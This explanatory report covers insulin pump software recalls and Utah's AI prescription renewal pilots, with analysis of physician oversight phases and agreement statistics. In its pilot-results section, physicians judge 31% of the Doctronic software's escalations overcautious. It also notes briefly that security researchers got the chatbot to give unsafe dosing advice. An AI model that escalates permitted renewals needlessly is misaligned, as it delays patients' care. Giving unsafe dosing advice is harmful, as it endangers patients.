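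Suppose a wearer's glucose is 280 before a half-hour gap in readings and 220 after it. It is falling by 10 every five minutes, so it should reach about 160 in another half-hour. If the software treated the trend as flat, it would predict 220 and give a correction dose the wearer didn't need.

Tandem phoned customers on 28 February 2025 and told them to turn Control-IQ+ off immediately. With it off, the pump would keep delivering insulin at the rates in the wearer's programmed profile. The record for the Mobi, Tandem's smaller pump, lists only 85 units. The FDA attributed the fault to a change in the software design.

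That August, Tandem began a correction for another fault. Some later versions of the software could deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor, causing low glucose. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records, lists 122,958 units. The FDA put this recall in Class II, a less serious class than that of the 85-pump recall, because the class depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, not on how many devices are affected.

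### Phone apps: lost decimal points and flat batteries

An app can cause an overdose even when the wearer has chosen the right dose. In late 2023, Insulet found that its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones ignored a decimal point if it was the first character entered. According to the FDA, if a user typed ".2" for 0.2 units, the app would request 2 units. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) mentions two reports of adverse events. The company released a corrected version on 7 December, about a week after its first notice, according to Fierce Biotech (2024), and the FDA classified the recall as Class I.

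People who take less than a unit at a time are often small children. Suppose one unit lowers a child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, and the child's background rate is 0.2 units an hour. The extra 1.8 units are enough to lower glucose by 270 mg/dL. The automated system can stop background insulin, but over four hours that withholds only 0.8 units. The child still has one unit too much and needs sugar quickly.

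The iPhone app had similar faults even after the Android app was fixed. According to the FDA, Insulet warned in May 2025 that the iPhone app might not recognise the decimal separator if the phone's region wasn't set to the United States, which could turn 0.1 units into 1 unit. Another fault duplicated a digit if the user pressed a number while magnifying the entry field. The FDA notes that this could also change the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, an error that would affect every later meal dose until somebody noticed it.

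Tandem's t:connect app caused the opposite problem. Version 2.7 for the iPhone, available from 12 February to 13 March 2024, repeatedly crashed and restarted. Each cycle increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained its battery. A pump with a flat battery delivers no insulin, not even the background dose. The recall applied to 85,863 devices, according to Medical Device Network.

On 26 March, Tandem asked users to update the app, but the new version did not fully solve the problem. It released another fix in August, and in October it told customers to delete and reinstall the app, according to the FDA. Meanwhile, the FDA passed on advice to charge the pump before going to sleep and always carry another way to take insulin. The app had disabled pumps even though they did not need the phone to run Control-IQ.

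### Leaks and false alarms in 2026

In March 2026, Insulet recalled Omnipod 5 pods that could have a small tear in their internal tubing, which let insulin leak inside the pod instead of reaching the wearer. A leak sometimes triggered an alarm, but other times wearers had no warning, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. Their glucose would rise, the software would increase the dose, and some of that insulin would leak too. Insulet knew of 18 serious cases when it announced the recall, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks*. Insulet added more lots to the recall on 10 April, and a week later the number of serious cases had reached 476, with no deaths.

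A leak can also make the software's record of how much insulin the wearer received inaccurate. Omnipod 5 bases each new pod's background rate on the wearer's recent total daily insulin. If that total includes leaked insulin, the next pod could in principle start at too high a rate. The FDA's notice reports no injuries of this kind.

Insulet announced a separate recall that spring for tears in the cannula, the fine tube that enters the skin. By 20 May, it had reported 24 serious injuries, according to the FDA.

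Tandem's main problem in 2026 was false alarms. Some Mobi pumps falsely detected a blockage in the tubing and stopped insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to *FDA* (2026), Newsroom America's report on the agency's notice. The company recalled certain pumps and sent new instructions to all other Mobi users.

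Other Tandem faults involved the parts that warn the wearer. The FDA explained that some versions of the Mobi's software falsely detected a failure in the small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and lost contact with the sensor and the phone app. The recall covered more than 17,700 pumps and involved four reported serious injuries, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*. In the larger t:slim X2, faulty speaker wiring could stop delivery, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. HCAM's *FDA Alert* gives 59 reported injuries for that fault.

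Engineers have a reason to stop an insulin pump that can no longer sound an alarm, but stopping it can lead to ketoacidosis within several hours in someone with type 1 diabetes. Other machines, such as a saw or a lift, are usually safe when they stop.

### Why injury counts are not rates

The ratio of injuries to devices for t:connect, 224 to 85,863 or about one in 380, has little meaning because nobody knows how many users had installed the faulty version, how long they used it, or how many injuries went unreported.

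US manufacturers must report a death or serious injury when they learn that their device may have caused or contributed to it, even if they have not established that it did. People with type 1 diabetes also develop ketoacidosis when they are ill or when ordinary tubing falls out, so some reports will involve a recalled device that was working properly. But a patient who recovers at home may never tell the company.

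Publicity also changes the number of reported injuries. When Tandem wrote to t:connect users on 26 March 2024, it knew of one injury that had needed medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. By mid-April, the total was 224. Some of those injuries may have happened between those dates, but the faulty version was no longer available by then. Many people had probably just learned why their pump had shut down, or Tandem may have begun looking through old complaints.

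Most of this uncertainty remains even with a better denominator. Insulet's second 2026 recall covered about 7 million pods, and customers had already used or let expire roughly 60% of them, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* (2026). That is at most one serious report for every 175,000 pods used or expired. If patients or doctors reported only one case in ten, the true figure would be one in 17,500. Most of the pods also probably had no tear.

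The counts therefore can't show that the Mobi's false alarms were more dangerous than Abbott's sensors, or that automated pumps are more dangerous than injections. Incident reports are good for learning how devices fail. A trial of 168 people would probably never have included a child whose parent typed ".2" on an Android phone. Measuring how often such harm happens requires following a defined group of users whether or not anything goes wrong, as in the one-year study the FDA ordered for Control-IQ.

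### What happens when part of the system fails

Automated pumps have several protections, and each depends on some other part of the system still working.

**Delivery limits** cap how much insulin the algorithm can give in one step. Control-IQ gives no more than 6 units in an automatic correction. In an adult whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, 6 units can still lower it by 240 mg/dL. A limit low enough to make every mistake harmless would also prevent the pump from treating glucose that is actually high.

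Suspending insulin when the system predicts low glucose is the most useful protection against a moderate overdose, because it starts before the wearer feels symptoms. It works only if the sensor is accurate.

When glucose readings are missing, automated insulin systems fall back on a preset or recent rate. After about 20 minutes without readings, Control-IQ returns the pump to the background rate in the wearer's profile, up to a maximum rate. Omnipod 5 uses the lower of the preset rate and its own recent automated rate. The MiniMed 780G can deliver a fixed rate based on recent insulin use for up to four hours before it returns to manual settings.

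These fallbacks are in regular use. If automation runs 94.2% of the time, it is off for about an hour and 20 minutes a day. Users sometimes turn it off deliberately, but lost signals and sensor changes also interrupt it. According to the FDA, an earlier Tandem recall included a fault called "Unexpected Open Loop", in which the pump stopped adjusting insulin to the sensor's readings.

A preset rate can also become out of date without anyone noticing, because the automation compensates for it. Suppose a wearer's profile gives 1 unit an hour, but she has lost weight and the software now usually gives 0.7. If the sensor fails at bedtime and the pump uses the old profile for eight hours, she receives 2.4 units too many. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, that is enough to take her from 140 to below 50. Omnipod 5's rule of choosing the lower rate would avoid this error, but it would leave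 glucose higher in someone whose needs had risen. Clinicians therefore still need to review the manual settings of patients who almost never use them.

**Alarms** require a person to deal with the problem. They don't help if the wearer sleeps through them, and after false alarms people learn to silence the pump without checking it. The Mobi's false blockage alarms were harmful partly because insulin delivery stayed off until somebody responded.

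Manual control is the last protection. The wearer turns off the automation, checks glucose with a finger-prick and gives insulin through the pump or a syringe. This takes a meter and unexpired insulin. The wearer must also know the right dose, which the software may have been calculating for years. A parent can do all this for a child, but an 85-year-old who lives alone and is already confused from low glucose probably can't.

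### What the FDA requires

The FDA created a device category for this software, the interoperable automated glycaemic controller, when it authorised Control-IQ in 2019. The category lets companies combine a sensor, a pump and an algorithm from different makers, but each part must meet its own rules.

The controller's maker must provide clinical data from people like the intended users and show in tests that those users can operate it safely. The maker must also specify which sensors and pumps are accurate enough to connect to the controller. The software must record its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so that investigators can work out whether the sensor, the algorithm or the pump caused a problem. When necessary, the FDA can require the maker to collect data on rare harms after the product goes on sale.

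The regulation requires the maker to show that treatment stays safe when communication is "interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption". Tandem's version 7.9 software misjudged glucose trends across this kind of gap. Tandem's testing evidently missed one combination of a gap and a high reading.

For a glucose sensor that controls a pump, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of a laboratory measurement, with high statistical confidence. The maker's study must also contain no reading below 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180 mg/dL. These standards apply to the sensor's design, but Abbott's problem arose in manufacturing, where each batch needs inspection even if the design is good.

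The agency also published broader guidance on physiological closed-loop devices in 2023. Much of it addresses hospital equipment, such as machines that control anaesthesia or fluids. It recommends that developers define when a device enters a fallback mode and what it then does, and that they study whether the operator can take over. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop watching it closely and may forget how to do the job themselves. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies usually follow such documents because reviewers will ask about the same points.

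### Which other drugs have a safe fallback

When automated dosing fails, the fallback requires a default dose that the patient can tolerate until somebody fixes the problem, and a person who can recognise the problem and act in time. Insulin meets both conditions fairly well when the patient is a capable adult or has an attentive parent. The background rate is usually safe for a night, a finger-prick test measures blood glucose in seconds, and sugar or an insulin injection can correct many errors at home.

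| Drug | Default if the software stops | When the default is unsafe | How somebody would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Last stable dose | New antibiotic, poor appetite, bleeding | INR at a clinic, or on a home meter |
| Apixaban | Current dose | Bleeding, or a marked fall in kidney function | Symptoms or a kidney test |
| Lithium | Current dose | Vomiting, diarrhoea, a new interacting drug | Blood level and kidney test |
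| Clozapine | Current dose | Two or more missed days, fever, a change in smoking | Questions, examination and blood tests |
| Sertraline | Current dose | Mania or new suicidal thoughts | A clinician or relative who notices |

Among the other drugs that patients take at home, warfarin comes closest to insulin. Someone with a steady INR can usually stay on the same dose for a week or more while a clinic fixes a software fault, and some patients own a meter to check their INR. Patients on apixaban can also stay on the same dose by default, but no home test would warn them if that dose had become wrong. Most people can safely continue sertraline, but someone other than the patient may have to notice the start of mania.

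Lithium and clozapine meet the conditions only while the patient is well. No single default suits both a lithium patient who has diarrhoea and one who has only missed a blood test, so a person would have to find out which has happened and arrange a test that day.

Some hospital infusions are better candidates for autonomous dosing than lithium managed at home through a phone app, even though the infusions are more dangerous, because hospital patients have a nurse nearby who can take over and patients at home don't. If software that adjusts a vasopressor loses its blood-pressure signal, it can hold the last rate for a minute or two while an alarm brings a nurse, who can measure the pressure and change the rate by hand.

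## The Utah renewal pilots and their first results

The FDA examined clinical data before insulin pumps that set their own doses went on sale. Doctronic's renewal software instead reached patients because Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company. Utah and Doctronic signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

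### What the agreement permits

Authorising a prescription without a licence is normally unlawful in Utah. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division will not act against the company when its software authorises a renewal, if the company follows the agreed procedures. The division also protects the clinician named on the prescription, but only if they do not deal with the patient directly.

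The waiver covers only enforcement by the state. An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any resulting claims against the state offices involved. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Before the software renews a drug, patients must prove their identity, so that nobody can collect extra supplies through several accounts. They can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it back to a Doctronic physician. The agreement limits how many renewals patients can have before they see a clinician, but leaves the number to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

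Utah requires telehealth providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but it exempts the software from this rule, which could make the problem of missing information worse. Doctronic must log each decision for review, but the patient's next doctor may see only another entry in the fill record.

To support its proposal, Doctronic cited a study that its founders had co-written on 500 urgent-care video visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study is weak evidence that the software can tell whether an old prescription still suits a patient.

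### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces physician review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after release | The same, plus requests for a physician by patients and pharmacists |
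| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, which is authoritative, it means the first 250 patients "processed through the system", with no division by drug class. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class.

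This makes a large difference for the riskier drugs. The formulary sorts 192 drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean 2,250 reviews, including 250 for anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs. Under the signed terms, if one patient in fifty asks for apixaban or rivaroxaban, physicians will review only about five of those requests before the software starts releasing renewals without prior approval.

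Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case.

State officials have said Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to phase two, but the agreement sets no pass mark for any of the measures in the table. None of those measures records whether a patient came to harm. Doctronic must separately report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a bleed and goes to the nearest emergency department may never tell the company. The agreement also calls for a yearly review of clinical outcomes in phase three but doesn't specify how Doctronic should collect the data.

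### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

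Physicians agreed with 69% of the software's decisions to escalate and judged the other 31% overcautious.

The press reports give percentages but no number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one was meant for 250 patients and was still running in August, so the results probably come from fewer than 250 people, some of whom requested several drugs. If there had been exactly 250 requests, the percentages would correspond to roughly these numbers:

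| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 164 |
| Software recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 11 |
| Software recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 5 |
| Software escalated, physician agreed | 48 |
| Software escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 22 |

Even with this many requests, the first physicians' true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 95%.

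The 97% figure is higher partly because of how the state counted. When the first physician objected, the software got another chance with a second physician, but nobody gave the approved cases a second chance to fail. Suppose two physicians each agree with 70% of a program's recommendations, and their judgements are independent. The chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.91, or 91%

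The chance that both physicians agree is only 49%, so counting agreement with either one can make a mediocre program look good. The 91% for the first physician is the better measure of the Doctronic software's performance.

Doctors disagree with each other, so some of the 9% may reflect ordinary differences in judgement. Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. That comparison is sensible, but the slides give no figures. A fair comparison would need two physicians to judge the same cases separately, including those the first approved. Even then, a second physician's disagreement wouldn't prove the first wrong. If one doctor asks for a recent kidney test and another would renew without it, the test may still show that the dose is too high.

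Agreement is also weak evidence of what happened to patients. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its software had gathered, so they could have missed the same problems as the software. To find out whether the renewals were safe, researchers would have to follow patients for weeks or months, record bleeds, falls and hospital visits, and compare the rates with those of similar patients who renewed their drugs elsewhere.

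The disputed cases matter more once prior review ends. If the software recommended 1,000 renewals a month and performed as it did in the first results, about 30 would be renewals that neither physician would have approved. The 5–10% sample reviewed in phase three would include only two or three of those, and the patients would already have the tablets by then.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing the overcautious decisions. The table lists 22 overcautious escalations and 48 that physicians thought were right. If a looser setting approved half of the first group and a tenth of the second, 11 patients would get their drugs sooner, but about five who needed a doctor's attention would not get it. The Office told readers of the results that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was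 not rushing to reduce it.

### How much risk a clean record leaves

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk in each case where its software and physicians disagreed, and every rating was none, minor, or minor to moderate.

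By the rule used for the insulin trials, finding no serious errors in 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. At that rate, a service issuing 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 serious errors. Finishing phase two without a serious error would bring the total to 1,250 patients and lower the limit to about 0.24%, assuming physicians noticed every error.

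Those limits are averages across the whole formulary. If only five of the patients took apixaban or rivaroxaban, a record with no serious errors would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 45% for those two drugs. Most of the other patients could be renewing antihistamines or stomach tablets, and their results would provide almost no information about anticoagulants.

The lack of reported harm also reflects the performance of the software and physicians together, because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Security researchers have gotten Doctronic's chatbot to give unsafe dosing advice, although the Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

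The evidence of benefit is no stronger. The Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust data, and it had put off most measurements of benefit until later phases. It had heard that people liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of missed medication to "friction" in getting a prescription. But that figure includes people who can't afford their drugs, a problem faster renewals would not solve.

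### The formulary and drugs that need tests

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the formulary excluded "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The list attached to the signed agreement includes several drugs that are hard to reconcile with that claim:

- **Flecainide** steadies an irregular heartbeat but can also trigger a dangerous one, especially in people with damaged hearts.
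- **Apixaban and rivaroxaban** need regular kidney tests.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can lower sodium and potassium to dangerous levels.

Later in the same memorandum, the Office proposed removing flecainide and requiring laboratory tests for the other three drugs. That requirement contradicts the statement that the formulary had already excluded drugs needing routine tests. Doctronic's own interview also asks patients whether they have completed the appropriate laboratory tests, and there would be little reason to ask if none of the drugs required any.

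The claim is accurate in a narrower sense. The list does not include warfarin, lithium or clozapine, which need the most regular blood tests, and the exclusion of injections rules out insulin. Before the launch, Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists also reviewed the list and had several riskier drugs removed.

But patients who take an excluded drug such as lithium can still be at risk from a renewal, because the formulary includes chlorthalidone, ibuprofen and lisinopril, which can all raise lithium levels. It also includes glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can cause low blood sugar when a patient eats less than usual.

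Partly because of the mistaken description, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records but not require it. The Office reasoned that the formulary excluded the drugs for which those records mattered most. That reasoning is much weaker for a patient taking apixaban than for one taking an antihistamine.

By August the formulary was down to 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare. In November HealthDay reported that the state had dropped two drugs, presumably including flecainide.

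### The medical board and Mello's critique

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the software was available to patients. It argued that every renewal requires someone to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without being reassessed may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

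The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The department invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

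The state's answer was reasonable for phase one, since suspending the pilot would have stopped renewals that doctors were already checking. But it did not resolve the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients receive the drug before a physician reviews their case. The state also did not explain why the board had heard so late. The agreement was already more than ten weeks old when the state announced the pilot.

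In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Physicians have a professional interest in keeping control of prescribing, but that doesn't refute their point about reassessment, which the Office had largely accepted in its own memorandum.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised other concerns in JAMA Health Forum in March. In her article, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she acknowledged safeguards such as physician review of the first 250 patients and a ban on using patient data for other purposes. According to TechTarget, she argued that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injured someone.

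Doctronic's public terms of service supported her concern. They denied liability for medical malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Patients could still sue, but the terms could have made it harder to win meaningful compensation. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals, and the state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

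Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hoped to add injected diabetes drugs once it had shown that the system was safe. The agreement lets the Office's director approve changes to Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, and does not require the medical board to be involved.

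Relations have since improved. The Office has set up a joint working group with the board and asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Mello is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

### The pilot since October 2026

Doctronic still needed a doctor's approval for every renewal in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). The pilot had therefore spent about nine months in phase one, and fully autonomous renewals had apparently not begun. The Office had started an independent review by August, but Origo still cited the results from May.

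The agreement's original 12-month term ended on 24 October. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, and the state had to decide before the term ended. HealthDay wrote on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, which suggests an extension but doesn't confirm one. If the agreement was not extended, Doctronic had 30 days to send the state a final report on harms, complaints and legal action.

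On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew long-term drugs for stable adults, Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Utah has a separate agreement with the company Legion Health. The state also signed agreements letting two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, test AI tools.

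Officials say they have learned from the first pilot. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, said August AI's programme would have outside evaluators, better links to health records, clearer accountability and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews.

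Nolla also has numerical pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase. Physicians can reduce their oversight only after they have agreed with at least 95% of the software's prescriptions and the software has missed no case that required immediate escalation.

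Doctronic's 91% would fail Nolla's agreement test, while its 97% would pass, so when a service gets less supervision could depend on how agreement is counted. Utah also set a clearer safety standard for acne creams than for anticoagulants, which is strange. Nolla's sample will be small, because physicians check prescriptions before release for only the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions weekly after release, and after that they review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

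The Associated Press reported in July that the FDA had signaled it would not step in, which lets the renewal pilot continue for now but is not a finding that the software is safe. Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal prescription law or the FDA's authority over medical devices. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) advised telehealth companies in November that federal device rules may still apply, depending on what a tool does and how its maker intends people to use it. The FDA could therefore take a stricter view later without a new law, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

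## Proposed monitoring and escalation designs

Doctronic's software assesses patients only when they ask for more tablets. Utah officials, other companies and a federal research agency have proposed ways to catch changes between requests, or at least limit the harm they do. The simplest designs exclude high-risk drugs and patients, and the most ambitious would use software to monitor each patient continuously.

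A hypothetical patient helps to compare these designs. He is 82, weighs 70 kg and takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation. His latest creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, and on day 0 a renewal service authorises a 90-day supply. In the third week he catches a stomach infection, becomes dehydrated and takes ibuprofen for the aches. His kidneys fail on day 20, and over the following week his creatinine rises to 2.4 mg/dL and his estimated creatinine clearance falls from about 51 mL per minute to about 23.

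Under the apixaban label, his dose should now be 2.5 mg twice a day. He also needs treatment for his kidneys within days, whatever his apixaban dose. But he isn't bleeding, and he assumes the infection is making him tired. Without an extra safeguard, the service will next assess him around day 90, ten weeks after his kidneys failed.

### Keeping drugs and patients out

Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI, signed an agreement with Utah on prescription renewals in mid-March 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the clinic's software may renew antidepressants such as sertraline and venlafaxine, and a few related drugs such as buspirone, which treats anxiety. It may not renew lithium, antipsychotics (including clozapine), valproate (an epilepsy drug that also steadies mood), sleeping tablets or controlled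 substances. The agreement also excludes any drug that needs a new laboratory test or ECG to be renewed safely.

Patients have to qualify too. They must be stable, have an existing treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The software must pass a request to a clinician if it finds any of the following:

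- suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm
- signs of mania, or of hypomania, its milder form
- a change related to pregnancy
- severe side effects or worsening symptoms
- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription

Patients can ask for a human reviewer at any time, and pharmacists can escalate a case themselves.

Excluding a drug works even if the software asks poor questions, because the software cannot renew it. The rule about hospital stays is less protective. A man who has been well for three years but started sleeping three hours a night a few days ago still meets it. The software then has to detect mania from his answers, and he may report that he has never felt better. Some drugs on the list also need monitoring in certain patients. For example, doctors may want an ECG for someone taking a high dose of citalopram, but TechRepublic's list includes the drug without mentioning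 a dose limit.

Patients on drugs excluded from automated renewal still need a clinician to renew their prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and people on lithium presumably wait for the same clinicians as other patients. The state hopes that automating simple renewals will give those clinicians more time for complex cases.

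Legion's software would not renew the 82-year-old's apixaban, so his usual clinic would remain responsible for it and might not test his kidneys before day 90 either. If he also took sertraline, which adds to the risk of bleeding on apixaban, the software could renew the sertraline while his kidneys were failing. None of the listed triggers concerns kidney function or anticoagulants.

Clinicians review Legion's first 250 requests before release, and the software must agree with them on more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 after release, with a threshold of 99%. Software can meet these thresholds while missing unsafe requests if such requests are rare. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe and clinicians judge every case correctly. Software that approved every request would have about an 89% chance of passing the first threshold and a 46% chance of passing the second. An agreement threshold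 therefore needs a separate limit on missed escalations, as Nolla's acne pilot has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on Legion, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, describes the phased review but gives no results.

### Ranking drugs by risk

A formulary can also sort the permitted drugs by risk so that the software starts with the safest. August AI's first formulary has about 148 drugs, and the company said it would begin with the lower-risk ones, FOX 13 reported. The company's software checks each request against the Surescripts fill record and looks for drug interactions, gaps in supply and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight. Like Doctronic's software, it can authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply but cannot change a dose.

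State officials said a new risk formula determines which drugs suit the programme, but news reports of the announcement don't explain how the formula works. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the general principle that the Office is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer can do and the harder that harm is to undo.

A useful formula would also have to include how often the right dose changes and how often the software misses the change. One simple version is:

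serious harms per 1,000 renewals = doses that have become wrong × share missed × share of those causing serious harm

Suppose a blood-pressure tablet is at the wrong dose in 20 of every 1,000 renewals. The software misses half of these, and one in ten of the missed cases causes serious harm. That makes 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 serious harm. An anticoagulant might be at the wrong dose in only 5 of every 1,000 renewals, with 80% missed and a quarter of those causing serious harm. That also makes 1. The two drugs would belong in the same tier, even though most people would consider the anticoagulant far riskier. (These numbers are invented, and the share missed is the hardest to estimate for real drugs.)

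Ranking by drug alone also ignores differences between patients. Lisinopril would probably rank low for most people but should rank much higher for someone who takes lithium. August AI's interaction check could identify that patient, because lithium would normally appear in the fill record, but not someone who has started taking ibuprofen from a supermarket.

Utah has also applied risk groups to Doctronic's supervision. Under the original agreement, the software could have started releasing anticoagulants without prior physician review when physicians had seen only a handful of such requests. The state has since changed the terms so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must still approve the move. If one request in fifty is for an anticoagulant or antiplatelet drug, the service will need to receive about 12,500 requests before that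 group can advance.

This is an improvement, although a group could reach 250 mostly through clopidogrel, an antiplatelet drug, with few patients on apixaban. Longer supervision also gives the physician no new information. If the 82-year-old asked for more tablets on day 30, a physician with only his fill record and a note that he felt tired could easily approve them.

August AI's pilot is too new to show whether its ranking works. The state plans to have outside evaluators examine each new product's expected benefit, the ways it might fail, and what evidence would change the decision to approve it.

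### Schedules for particular drugs

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed fixed schedules for several riskier drugs on Doctronic's formulary.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Safety questions at every request; a first supply of 30 days; a physician visit around day 90; a physician review twice a year after that; current laboratory results on file before release |
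| Short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone | No renewal by the software alone |
| Long-term prednisone | A physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test for salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |

For the anticoagulants and clopidogrel, the software would ask about signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, black stools, or blood in the urine. It would also ask about possible symptoms of bleeding in the brain, any recent or planned invasive procedure, and whether the patient had recently started taking aspirin or another NSAID. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. At the day-90 visit, the physician would check kidney function and whether the patient still needed the drug.

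These questions could reveal symptoms that a patient would not think to mention, but most would detect harm only after it had started. None covers vomiting, diarrhoea or drinking too little, which could warn of kidney trouble before any bleeding. The laboratory rule could fill that gap, but the memorandum doesn't define "current". The rule adds little if a one-year-old result counts, but if the result must be less than a month old, the patient needs a blood test for every monthly supply. The rule also covers clopidogrel, although doctors don't normally adjust its dose for kidney function.

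Under this schedule, the 82-year-old would get 30 days of tablets on day 0 and return by day 30. If he remembered taking ibuprofen and knew it was an NSAID, he would report it, and a physician would review his case ten days after his kidneys failed. If his kidneys had failed without ibuprofen, he could truthfully answer "no" to every question. His creatinine result from day 0 would still look recent, so the software would probably renew the full dose, and the kidney failure might go unnoticed until the visit around day 90. If he had already completed that visit and moved to twice-yearly reviews, the failure could go unnoticed for five months.

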